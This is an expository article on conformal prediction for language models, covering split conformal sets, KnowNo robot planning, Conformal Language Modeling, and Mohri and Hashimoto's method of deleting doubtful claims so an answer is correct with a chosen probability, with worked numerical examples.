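# Mohri and Hashimoto's conformal factuality and the earlier conformal methods for language models

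## Conformal prediction when the possible answers can be listed

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that deletes doubtful claims from a language model's answer until what remains is correct with a probability that the user chooses. The method is a form of conformal prediction, a family of statistical techniques that turn any model's scores into outputs with a chosen error rate. Conformal prediction needs labelled examples (questions with known correct answers), but it makes no assumption about how the model works or how good it is. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Craig Saunders published an early form of it in 1999. The technique normally returns a set of candidate answers, called a prediction set, instead of a single answer. Its guarantee concerns coverage, the probability that this set contains a correct answer.

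Early applications of conformal prediction to language models mostly dealt with cases where all the possible answers could be listed, such as the four options of an exam question or the tokens (words and pieces of words) that a model could generate next.

### Split conformal prediction

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which keeps some labelled examples out of the model's training and uses them only to set a threshold. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the general procedure, which works as follows for a multiple-choice question.

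1. Choose a score that is high when an answer looks wrong to the model. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the answer.
2. Take n questions with known answers, the calibration set, and compute the score of the true answer to each.
3. Choose a tolerable error rate α. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
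4. For a new question, score every option and keep each one whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Take nine calibration questions and α = 0.2, which asks for coverage of at least 80%. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score. Suppose that the nine scores are 0.04, 0.09, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.45, 0.58, 0.70 and 0.91. The threshold is then 0.70, and an option stays if its probability is 0.30 or more. For a new question the model might give these probabilities:

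| Option | Probability | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.52 | yes |
| B | 0.33 | 0.67 | yes |
| C | 0.12 | 0.88 | no |
| D | 0.07 | 0.93 | no |

The prediction set is {A, B}. If the model had assigned 0.95 to A, the set would have been {A}, so the size of the set varies with the model's confidence. Nine examples are too few for some targets. For a 95% target, the procedure would need the tenth smallest of nine scores, which doesn't exist, so it keeps all the options.

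The 80% figure depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration examples and the new case would not change their joint probability. Questions drawn independently from the same source satisfy this. The score of the new question's true answer is unknown, but under exchangeability it is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks when ordered with the nine calibration scores. It is therefore among the eight smallest with probability 8/10, and in that case it is at or below the threshold and the true answer is in the set. In general, the probability that the set contains the true answer is k/(n+1), where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. This probability is always at least 1−α. If no two scores tie, coverage is also at most 1−α+1/(n+1), so it is close to the target when there are enough calibration examples.

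The coverage guarantee does not require the model to be accurate. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even random scores give valid coverage. The sets are then random selections of options, large enough to include the correct answer as often as required but useless in practice. Good scores give the same guarantee with smaller sets.

The argument gives a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets and new cases, not for each topic, user or threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Sets that always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B have 90% coverage. One remedy is to calibrate separately for each group, which requires defining the groups beforehand and having labelled examples from each. In the most general case, no method can achieve the target coverage for every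 possible input.

Averaging over calibration sets also matters, especially when the sets are small. The nine questions drawn determine the threshold, and the threshold determines the actual coverage. Across calibration sets, this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters n+1−l and l, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. In the nine-question example, the distribution has mean 0.80 and standard deviation 0.12, and about one calibration set in fourteen leads to coverage below 60%. With 1,000 examples and a 90% target, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using roughly that many examples for most purposes.

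### Exam questions and robot plans

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, applied this procedure to LLaMA-13B, an open model from early 2023 that is very weak by present standards. The questions came from 16 subjects of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. They averaged the model's probabilities for the letters A to D over ten prompts and scored each letter as 1 minus its average probability. In each subject, they calibrated on a random half of the questions, tested on the other half, and averaged the results over 100 such splits.

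With a 90% target, coverage held in every subject, but the sets were large, averaging 2.4 of the four options in marketing and 3.7 in formal logic. At an 80% target, the same two subjects averaged 1.6 and 3.2 options. The model's first choice was right more often on questions with small sets, and Kumar and colleagues propose sending questions with large sets to a human reviewer. Some subjects had only about 50 questions for calibration, for which the Beta formula implies that coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about four percentage points. Averaging over 100 splits smooths out this variation, but it still affects a user who calibrates only once.

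Kumar and colleagues also deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption by calibrating on one subject and testing on another. When they calibrated on high-school computer science and tested on business ethics, coverage fell to about 83%, below the 90% target. The deviations were smaller between related subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge. These results are consistent with the theorem, which covers only new questions of the same kind as the calibration questions. Anyone deploying such a system therefore needs to know what kind of questions it will receive.

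*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) has a language model write the options, which an exam would supply. The model plans a robot's actions in a system called KnowNo. If a user asks for the bowl to go in the microwave, and the counter holds a metal bowl and a plastic one, the model writes four candidate actions and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns probabilities to the letters labelling the five options, and the calibrated threshold determines which options to keep. If one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks a human to choose among them. The coverage guarantee then becomes a guarantee on finishing the task, as long as the human chooses correctly and the robot can execute the action.

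Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios and adjusted the threshold so that the target would hold for 99% of calibration sets, a stronger guarantee than the marginal one. In simulated table-top tasks with an 85% target, KnowNo stayed closer to the target overall than the alternatives, and the paper reports that it needed 10–24% less human help than the baselines. On a real robot arm that sorted toy food over several steps, with a 75% target, KnowNo completed 74% of trials, against 38% for a robot that never asked for help. KnowNo asked at 58% of steps, compared with 72% for a baseline that added up the model's raw probabilities and had been tuned to the same planning success in simulation. Even so, 92% of KnowNo's trials involved a human at some point. In another test, a poorer score led to more requests for help. GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, still met an 85%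 target but needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM-2L.

The fifth option, "an option not listed here", preserves the guarantee when the model's list is bad. If none of the four actions is right, this option is the correct label, so the set can still contain it, and the human supplies the missing action. This works for a robot with a supervisor, but the option gives no answer to someone who asks a chatbot a factual question.

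A prediction set can also be used to shorten the list of options. *Prune 'n Predict* (Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues, 2025) deletes the options outside the set and asks the model the question again. This helps only if the accuracy gained from having fewer wrong options outweighs the loss on the roughly 5% of questions where pruning removes the right answer. The paper tests three small open models on three benchmarks, with 4, 10 and 15 options per question and a 95% coverage target. With the models' own probabilities as scores, accuracy rose or stayed level in 19 of the 27 combinations, and nine of the gains were statistically significant. The largest was 6.43 percentage points, for Llama-3 choosing among 15 software tools. There was no real gain on the ordinary four-option MMLU. The conformal guarantee applies only to the pruned list and does not cover the answer the model picks from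 it.

### Sets of next tokens

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing one token from a fixed vocabulary, so the possible answers at each step can be listed. A common way to choose is nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p, say 0.9. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023), in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, asked whether such a set contains the correct next word 90% of the time, where the correct word is the one that follows in a human-written text. Their score for a word is the total probability of all words at least as likely as it. On 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, with OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the calibrated threshold was always above the nominal p. The models were overconfident, especially when their distributions were most concentrated, and the larger models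 were moderately more so. Correcting for this made little difference to the quality of the generated text on two automatic measures.

Exchangeability is a problem here because the words of a text depend on each other and on their order. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the calibration with one token from each sentence, which makes the tokens close to independent, and got similar results. Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, instead recalibrate at every token. They find the points in the calibration texts where the model's internal state was most similar to its current state, and give those more weight. Their guarantee is weaker because the coverage bound is 1−α minus a term for the mismatch between calibration and test data, and that term is hard to estimate.

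In exchange, the nearest-neighbour method produces much smaller sets. With a 90% target and a 350-million-parameter OPT model, the sets from Ravfogel and colleagues' method contained the true next token 99% of the time, but they held 90% of the vocabulary on average. The nearest-neighbour method, using squared distance to measure similarity, covered the true token about 94% of the time with 17% of the vocabulary. In machine translation, its coverage fell up to eight points short of the target. To measure coverage, Ulmer and colleagues had to feed the model the human reference text up to each token, because once a model writes freely there is no reference for what should come next.

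Coverage for each token does not guarantee that the whole sentence is true. *Conformal Autoregressive Generation* (Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez, 2023) builds sets of whole sequences token by token, and proves that coverage of 1−α at each step guarantees coverage of only (1−α)^L for a sequence of L tokens. With 90% coverage per step, the guarantee for a 20-token sentence is about 12%. Guaranteeing 90% for the whole sentence would take about 99.5% per step, which would require larger sets.

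Even if the set contains the right token at every step, the model still has to pick one. After "The capital of Australia is", a set with both "Canberra" and "Sydney" covers the truth, but a draw from it may produce a false sentence. A token that differs from the reference may also begin an equally true sentence. Mohri and Hashimoto set token methods aside on the grounds that covering the right tokens does not ensure a correct sequence.

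KnowNo keeps errors from compounding over several steps. Ren and colleagues score each calibration plan by its least confident correct step, so one threshold covers the whole plan. When several options remain at a step, a human picks the right one and keeps the robot on the correct path, a safeguard that ordinary text generation lacks.

### Scores for free text

Several methods do judge a free-text answer as a whole, or one of its sentences, without any list of options.

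Semantic uncertainty, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing. It then computes the entropy of the groups, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning. If ten samples all name the same city in different words, the entropy is zero. If eight name one city and two name another, it is about 0.5 (with natural logarithms), and it rises as the answers spread over more groups.

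SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul and colleagues (2023), samples more responses to the same prompt and checks each sentence of the original response against them. It treats a sentence as doubtful if the other samples contradict it or fail to support it. The simplest approach is to prompt the model to state its confidence as a number or in words.

All three can rank outputs from more to less trustworthy, but they do not guarantee an error rate. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in every sample, and both sampling methods will then assign it high confidence. A stated confidence of 80% is also just generated text, and answers given with it need not be right 80% of the time. Ren and colleagues included a version of stated confidence among their baselines. They had the model label itself "certain" or "uncertain" and called for help when it was uncertain. This did well at some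 success levels, but the user could not set the error rate.

Conformal prediction could in principle supply what these scores lack, since it accepts any score. The difficulty is the last step, forming the prediction set, which nominally requires testing every possible answer against the threshold, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. When the answer is a number, this can be manageable even though there are infinitely many possibilities, because the set is often an interval and a computer only has to find its two ends. That shortcut depends on numbers being ordered, and sentences have no such ordering. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens, and most answers people want from a chatbot are longer than that.

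The survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas et al., 2024) lists this combinatorial explosion as one of two main challenges for text generation. The other is that each token depends on the ones before it. Treating each question and its complete response as a single example removes the second challenge, provided that the questions are exchangeable. The combinatorial explosion remains, and faster computers would not solve it, because the resulting set would be too large to read. Any set that contained "The capital of Australia is Canberra" would also have to include the countless other sentences that score just as well, among them every paraphrase of the right answer and possibly many wrong answers.

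## Conformal Language Modeling: sampling whole responses and selecting reliable parts

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds a prediction set from sampled responses, because nobody can list every possible answer to an open question. The method samples complete responses one after another and calibrates the rule for when to stop. The set only has to contain one acceptable response, not every paraphrase of the right answer. A second method in the same paper picks out individual sentences that are likely to be correct. Quach and colleagues first released the paper in June 2023 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

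### Sampling until the set is good enough

The method defines an acceptable response using an admission function, which returns 1 if a response is good enough for its prompt and 0 if it isn't. The idea comes from Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2020), who in *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* counted a prediction set as correct if it contained any admissible answer, not only the labelled one. The function usually compares the response with a human-written reference, so it is available for the calibration examples but not for a new prompt. Quach and colleagues consider real users the most reliable judges, though expensive ones.

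For a new prompt, the procedure has three thresholds:

1. Sample a response from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality score is below λ₂. The experiments use the model's own probability for the response, adjusted for length.
3. Discard it if its similarity to any response already in the set is above λ₁.
4. Otherwise add it to the set and compute a confidence score for the set as a whole. Stop if this score has reached λ₃.
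5. If not, go back to step 1, up to a fixed budget of samples (20 in the experiments).

In one of the paper's chest X-ray examples, the procedure sampled reports until the set's confidence, the sum of the reports' quality scores, reached the threshold λ₃ of 0.000282. The first two reports scored 0.0000145 and 0.0000198, so sampling continued. The third scored 0.00536, which took the sum past the threshold, and the procedure returned all three reports. Only the third passed the admission test.

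A toy model in the paper shows how many samples such a rule might need. Suppose each response is acceptable with the same known probability p, independently of the others. The chance that k responses all fail is (1−p)^k, which is at most ε once k reaches ⌈log ε / log(1−p)⌉. For ε = 0.1, a language model that gives acceptable responses 30% of the time needs 7 samples. One that does so 5% of the time needs 45, and its first 20 samples would include an acceptable response only 64% of the time. In practice, p is unknown and varies between prompts, so the procedure uses the responses' scores to determine when to stop sampling, with thresholds set using labelled examples.

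### Certifying the thresholds

Split conformal prediction picks one threshold from a sorted list of scores, which doesn't work for three interacting thresholds. Quach and colleagues instead use Learn Then Test (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), a calibration method that takes a finite list of settings, here combinations of λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃. For each setting, it uses the calibration data to test the hypothesis that the error rate is above ε. A setting is usable only if that hypothesis is rejected.

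To test a setting, run the sampling procedure on n calibration prompts and count the prompts for which the set contains no acceptable response. If there are k such failures, the p-value is the probability of k or fewer failures when the true failure rate is exactly ε:

p-value = P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ k)

With 100 prompts and ε = 0.1, four failures give a p-value of 0.024 and five give 0.058. At the 5% level, a setting passes only if it fails on at most four of the 100 prompts. With 1,000 prompts the limit is about 84, so a larger calibration set allows an observed failure rate much closer to the target.

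This works for one setting, but ten values for each of three thresholds make 1,000 settings, and some bad ones would pass by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of settings. With 100 prompts, only a setting with no failures would then pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a less conservative alternative called fixed sequence testing. It puts the settings in order beforehand, tests each at the full 5% and stops at the first one that doesn't pass. The order must not depend on the data used for the tests, so Quach and colleagues use a separate part of the calibration data to find the most promising settings and rank them. Among the settings that pass, they choose the one with the best balance of small sets and few unnecessary samples.

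The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ over calibration sets, the returned set for a new prompt contains an acceptable response with probability at least 1−ε. If δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, at least 95% of calibration sets lead to coverage of 90% or more. This is stronger than a marginal guarantee. Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024) show in *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* that it implies marginal coverage of at least (1−ε)(1−δ), or 85.5% in this case. They also note that, despite its name, conformal language modeling is not strictly conformal prediction. It requires independent prompts from a single distribution, which is somewhat stronger than exchangeability and rules out successive turns of a conversation.

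When no setting passes, the algorithm returns "null", and the user has to give up on the task or accept the set of all possible answers, which is useless for free text. A common reason is that the 20 samples too often contain no acceptable answer, which no choice of thresholds can fix. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the calibration set to estimate the lowest error rate that can be guaranteed. If all 20 samples fail on 150 of 999 calibration questions, that rate is about 15%. Lowering it requires more samples per question or a better model.

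### X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia

Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, using models that are small and old by today's standards. Two of the tasks use ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

| Task | Model | A response passes if | A sentence passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports (MIMIC-CXR) | Vision Transformer with GPT-2 small | an automatic labeller gives it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report | its ROUGE-L with a sentence of that report is at least 0.4 |
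| News summaries (CNN/DM) | T5-XL, about 3 billion parameters | its ROUGE-L with a human summary is above 0.35 | its ROUGE-L with a sentence of a human summary is at least 0.4 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | LLaMA-13B | it exactly matches a listed answer, apart from case, articles and punctuation | not tested |

"Conformal Language Modeling" reports 100 trials per task with δ = 0.05. Each trial used 10% of the data to rank the settings, 20% (roughly 1,500 to 3,100 examples) to certify them and 70% to measure the results. The baseline drew the same number of samples for every prompt and rejected none. The other two versions based the set's confidence on the model's probabilities, using either the best response's score or the sum of all the scores.

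In all three tasks, the average error rate stayed at or below the target. The two probability-based versions came close to the target, so they were not overly cautious. On TriviaQA, their sets were less than half the size of the baseline's, measured by the area under the curve of set size across the achievable error rates. On the two tasks with longer texts, the baseline's sets were competitive in size, but it drew too many samples for easy prompts, while scoring the set by its best response wasted far fewer samples.

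However, the achievable error rates can be high. Quach and colleagues set ε to 0.7 in their worked examples of X-ray reports and news summaries, which guarantees an acceptable response only 30% of the time.

Kladny and colleagues later repeated the three tasks with only 600 calibration examples and a marginal target of 70%, using Llama-2 7B for the trivia questions. Quach and colleagues' method returned an average of 14.4 reports per X-ray, and in 24% of calibrations it could not certify any setting. It also needed an admission check on all 20 samples for every calibration X-ray, or 12,000 checks in total, which would be a lot of work if a radiologist had to make them. Halving the limit to 10 samples raised the share of failed calibrations to 82%. Kladny and colleagues' alternative stops checking at the first acceptable response and calibrates the stopping rule and the filters one at a time.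 It needed about 4.2 checks per X-ray and returned 7.4 reports on average, but failed in 20% of calibrations. On TriviaQA it returned 1.2 answers per question, compared with 2.0 for Quach and colleagues' method.

All these figures depend on the admission function. Quach and colleagues prove that if this function never accepts a bad response, the guarantee also holds for the true standard, even if it rejects some good responses. Exact matching on TriviaQA roughly meets this condition, since it mostly errs by rejecting correct answers with unexpected wording.

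The X-ray test is crude because its 14 labels don't distinguish the left lung from the right. The third report in the example above passed although it placed scarring in the right lung instead of the left. Word overlap is also a crude test. For a news story about boat debris off Oregon, one sampled summary said the debris was "suspected to be" from the 2011 Japanese tsunami, and another said it "may be" from the tsunami. Both added that biologists considered the environmental threat small. The first passed and the second failed. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) makes a more general objection, that such criteria may admit incomplete or misleading responses.

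### Keeping reliable sentences

A reader who gets 14 reports, of which perhaps one is acceptable, still has to find it. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that sets are less useful when a system must give one answer or abstain. A response that fails as a whole may still contain correct sentences, which Quach and colleagues' second method is designed to identify.

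Conformal Language Modeling splits every response in the set into components, which in the experiments are sentences. Each sentence gets a confidence score, and the method keeps those that score at least γ. A second admission function determines whether each sentence is correct, and a calibration prompt counts as a failure if even one kept sentence is wrong. The binomial test then certifies values of γ as before, and the method uses the certified value that keeps the most sentences on average.

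With probability at least 1−δ over calibration sets, the kept sentences for a new prompt are all correct with probability at least 1−α. This is stricter than requiring each sentence to be correct with that probability, because ten sentences that are each 95% likely to be correct could easily include an error. An empty selection counts as a success. Calibration uses the sentences from all 20 samples, so the guarantee also covers the smaller sets that the stopping rule returns. With δ = 0.05 for each of the two guarantees, both hold for at least 90% of calibration sets.

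The first version of the paper, from June 2023, already included this mechanism, eight months before Mohri and Hashimoto's paper. That version's abstract described the mechanism as identifying phrases or sentences that are "each independently correct".

Quach and colleagues tested the selection on X-ray reports and news summaries, scoring sentences in two ways. One used the probability the language model had given the sentence. This score can be too low for a correct sentence that comes after a wrong one, because the model conditions on what it has already written. The other used a separate classifier to judge each sentence by itself. For the news task, this was a T5-XXL model trained to recognise whether one text follows from another. Selection with the classifier kept more sentences at the same error limit. The appendix also reports better recall for it, meaning that the kept sentences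 matched more of the sentences in the human reference.

In the X-ray example with the misplaced scarring, where α was 0.7, the method left the scarring out. It kept the finding that the outline of the heart was normal, but also "AP and lateral views of the chest", which describes the type of image, not the patient. For another X-ray, none of five sampled reports was acceptable and the method kept no sentences. For the boat story, with α = 0.3, it kept several versions of the main point and dropped the details. It kept nothing for an article on prostate cancer. Quach and colleagues suggest that smaller components might have helped there, because "hormone therapy" looked reliable even though no complete sentence did.

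A sentence again counts as correct if its wording is similar enough to a reference. "There is pleural effusion" and "There is no pleural effusion" state opposite findings, but their ROUGE-L score is 0.89, far above the cut-off of 0.4. The certified error rate for sentences therefore limits mismatches with the reference text, and the rate of false statements could be higher.

The kept sentences are also fragments of several responses and don't form a single answer. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, calibrate the sampling distribution so that the model either gives a whole response whose combined claim scores pass a threshold or abstains. On mathematics problems with strict targets, their method gave complete, correct solutions more often than Mohri and Hashimoto's, which deletes claims. On biographies, an AI judge preferred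 the new method's answers when it gave one, but rated it lower on average when refusals were included.

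## Conformal factuality: deleting claims from one response until the rest is supported

Quach and colleagues' method keeps sentences from several responses, so someone still has to turn them into an answer. Mohri and Hashimoto's method, which they call conformal factuality, takes a single response and returns it, usually with fewer claims.

Christopher Mohri is a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, where Tatsunori Hashimoto is an assistant professor. Mohri's earlier work concerned when a model should not answer. In *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor*, Mohri, Andor and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to accept or reject the output of a first one. In *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, Mao, Mohri and colleagues (2023) studied how to send each input to the most suitable expert. The task in the rejection paper was to rewrite a sentence so that it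 makes sense outside its passage. A sentence can have many correct rewrites, so Mohri and colleagues labelled 2,000 examples by hand instead of trying to list them all. The rejection method accepts or rejects the whole output, whereas conformal factuality can keep part of it.

### Correctness as coverage

Conformal prediction guarantees that a set contains the truth, but someone who asks a chatbot a question wants a correct answer. Mohri and Hashimoto connect the two through entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" entails "Lincoln was born in the United States", but the reverse doesn't hold. The entailment set of an output y consists of all the statements that entail it:

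E(y) = {y′ : y′ entails y}

The output y is correct if the reference truth y\* entails it, which by definition happens exactly when y\* is in E(y). A coverage guarantee for E(y) is therefore a guarantee that y is correct. E(y) is far too large to list, but the guarantee doesn't require listing it.

Mohri and Hashimoto illustrate this with the question of where Abe Lincoln was born. The correct answer is Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky. Suppose that a model answers "Louisville, Kentucky" and then gives vaguer and vaguer answers:

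| Output | Its entailment set includes | Is the truth in the set? |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln was born in Louisville, Kentucky | statements that name a place in Louisville | no |
| Lincoln was born in Kentucky | all of those, and statements that name any other place in Kentucky | yes |
| Lincoln was born in the United States | all of those, and statements that name a place in any other state | yes |
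| (no claim) | every statement | yes |

A vaguer answer has a larger entailment set, which is more likely to contain the truth. In earlier methods, a large set was a burden because the reader had to look through it. In conformal factuality, the reader sees only the output, but a larger set means a less informative answer.

The reference can be a single sentence, the Wikipedia pages on a subject, or everything that a Google search can find. An expert, a crowd worker or an automated fact checker can judge entailment, and the guarantee is relative to that judge and that reference. A true claim that the reference doesn't support counts as an error.

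### Backing off to a safe answer

The table shows an example of back-off, which means replacing an output with a less specific one. A back-off function F produces an output F_t(x) for each question x and threshold t, and a higher threshold should give a more cautious output. At the highest threshold it must return the empty answer, which makes no claim and so can't be wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto call a back-off function sound if it meets this requirement.

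Each calibration question then gets a score r, the lowest threshold from which every stricter one is safe, meaning that it gives a correct output:

r(x, y\*) = inf{t : y\* ∈ E(F_j(x)) for every j ≥ t}

If the four outputs in the Lincoln table have thresholds 0 to 3, r is 1. The condition on stricter thresholds is needed because a language model does the rewriting and could introduce a new error. If the output at threshold 2 were wrong, r would be 3, even though the output at threshold 1 was correct.

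The rest is split conformal prediction, which picks a threshold q from the n sorted calibration scores and uses it for every new question. If the questions are exchangeable and the back-off function is sound, then

P(the output at threshold q is correct) ≥ 1−α

If the entailment sets are also nested, there is an upper bound:

P(the output at threshold q is correct) ≤ 1−α+1/(n+1)

Nested means that the set for each threshold contains the sets for all lower thresholds, so an output that has become correct stays correct as the threshold rises. The lower bound holds without nesting. The new question's r falls below q with probability at least 1−α, by the ranking argument used for multiple-choice questions, and the output is correct at every threshold above r. But without nesting, an output may also be correct at some threshold below r, which can push the success rate above the upper bound. The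 proof also assumes that no two scores tie. Mohri and Hashimoto adapted the theorem from the standard one and say that the score r is the only difference in the analysis.

The theorem applies when α is at least 1/(n+1), so 25 calibration questions support targets of up to about 96%. It does not guarantee that the answers are useful, because a function that returned the empty answer to every question would satisfy the lower bound.

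### Splitting, scoring and merging

To get useful answers, the back-off function should remove the doubtful parts of a response first. Mohri and Hashimoto build such a function from sub-claims, small statements split off from the response, and use GPT-4 at every stage:

1. GPT-4 answers the question.
2. A second prompt tells GPT-4 to break the answer into small, independent claims without adding information.
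3. Each sub-claim gets a score, which should be higher for claims that are more likely to be true.
4. The program drops every sub-claim that scores below the threshold.
5. GPT-4 merges the remaining sub-claims into a new answer. If none remain, it replies that it doesn't know enough.

There are two practical ways to score a sub-claim. In confidence scoring, GPT-4 gives the sub-claim a number between 0 and 1. The prompt includes "The earth is round" as an example of a 1 and the birthdays of little-known people as an example of a 0. Frequency scoring, which resembles SelfCheckGPT, samples five more answers to the same question. GPT-4 then checks the sub-claim against each answer and records 1 if the answer supports it, −1 if the answer contradicts it and 0 if the answer is unrelated. The confidence score breaks ties.

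Calibration requires an annotator to judge the outputs. An answer with 20 sub-claims has up to 20 shortened versions, one for each place where the threshold could fall, and because the remaining sub-claims are merged into a new text, the annotator may in principle have to check every version. Mohri and Hashimoto avoid this by assuming that merging adds and removes nothing, so that the merged text is correct exactly when every sub-claim in it is correct. In terms of sets, the entailment set of the merged text is the intersection of the entailment sets of its sub-claims. The annotator then only has to label each sub-claim once, and r is the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or the lowest possible threshold if there are no false claims. The assumption also makes the sets nested, because dropping a sub-claim removes one set from the intersection, which cannot shrink the intersection.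 The upper bound therefore also holds.

Take nine calibration answers, and suppose for simplicity that the score adds the stated confidence to the support count. A sub-claim that four of the five resampled answers support, with the fifth neutral and a confidence of 0.6, scores 4.6. The highest-scoring false claims in the nine answers score 0.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.8, 2.1, 2.7, 3.0, 3.2 and 4.1. At α = 0.2 the threshold is again the eighth smallest score, here 3.2. A new answer about Lincoln might contain these sub-claims:

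| Sub-claim | Score | True? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln was the 16th president of the United States | 4.6 | yes | yes |
| Lincoln led the Union during the Civil War | 3.9 | yes | yes |
| Lincoln practised law in Illinois | 3.0 | yes | no |
| Lincoln was born in Idaho | 1.2 | no | no |

The merged answer is that Lincoln was the 16th president and led the Union during the Civil War. Any threshold between 1.2 and 3.0 would have removed the false birthplace and kept the legal career, but the program has no information about which claims are false and has to use the same threshold for every answer. With α = 0.3 the threshold would be 3.0 and the third claim would stay, while with α = 0.1 it would be 4.1 and only the first claim would stay.

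As with multiple-choice questions, the quality of the scores affects only how useful the output is. A poor scoring function gives some true claims low scores and some false claims high ones, so the threshold has to be high, which removes much of the answer. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) also treats the scoring function as critical when the model answers from retrieved documents.

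### Biographies, search queries and mathematics

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method with GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024. They took the first 50 prompts from each of three datasets: FActScore (requests for biographies of named people), Natural Questions (real Google queries) and MATH (mathematics problems). They labelled the sub-claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in the crowd-workers' labels used in earlier work. They labelled each sub-claim as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, and counted the first two as correct. They finished the labelling before running any experiments.

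To check the theorem, Mohri and Hashimoto randomly split each set of 50 answers into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing. They set the threshold on the first half, counted the fully correct answers in the second, and repeated this 1,000 times. With frequency scoring, the average share of correct answers closely followed the target on all three datasets. This confirms that the procedure works as the theorem predicts, but randomly splitting one small dataset makes the two halves exchangeable by design, so the experiment doesn't test how the method performs on a different mix of questions. They also counted correct answers using the sub-claim labels, which assumes that the merged text was faithful to the sub-claims.

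Individual splits varied more, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. With 25 calibration answers and an 80% target, the Beta formula gives a standard deviation of about eight points in the true success rate. Measuring that rate on only 25 test answers adds noise.

A second experiment measured how much of the answers survived. It calibrated on all the answers but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each answer. The results for frequency scoring were:

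| Dataset | Fully correct before | Fully correct after | Sub-claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Natural Questions | just over 75% | about 15 points higher | about a quarter |
| MATH | about 75% | about 15 points higher | about a tenth |

The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, with FActScore starting at 30% and MATH rising from 75% to 95%. In both sets of figures, the FActScore biographies improved most and lost the most claims. A biography contains many small facts about someone who may be obscure, and a single false one makes the whole answer count as wrong.

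GPT-4's starting points are now out of date. OpenAI reported that seven later models, tested on FActScore without web access, made false claims at average rates between 3.7% and 37.7%. These rates are shares of claims, so they aren't directly comparable with the share of fully correct answers. Even at 3.7%, a biography with 20 claims would be free of errors less than half the time if the errors were independent.

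Mohri and Hashimoto compared frequency and confidence scoring with two baselines, random scores and scores that favour claims near the start of the answer, to show what the model's own judgement adds. They also compared both methods with an ideal scorer that had access to the labels. They found that both methods gave a reasonable balance between correctness and content, and they recommend either one in practice.

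To reach 80% on the biographies, the method usually shortened answers rather than rejecting the hard ones outright, and most answers lost around half of their sub-claims. The amount varied from answer to answer. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried replacing each claim's score with the claim's rank within its own answer, which removes a more even share from each answer but slightly more overall.

### What the shortened answers look like

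The biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date and place of birth and an award nomination, but kept his work for *The Globe and Mail*, his books and his teaching. For the architect Zelma Wilson, a paragraph about solar energy, public buildings and mentoring shrank to one sentence: "Zelma Wilson was an American architect." For the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera, nothing was left, and the output recommended a search engine. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) describes the same trade-off for agents that look up their own evidence. With stricter targets, fewer answers keep any content, but more of those that do are fully supported.

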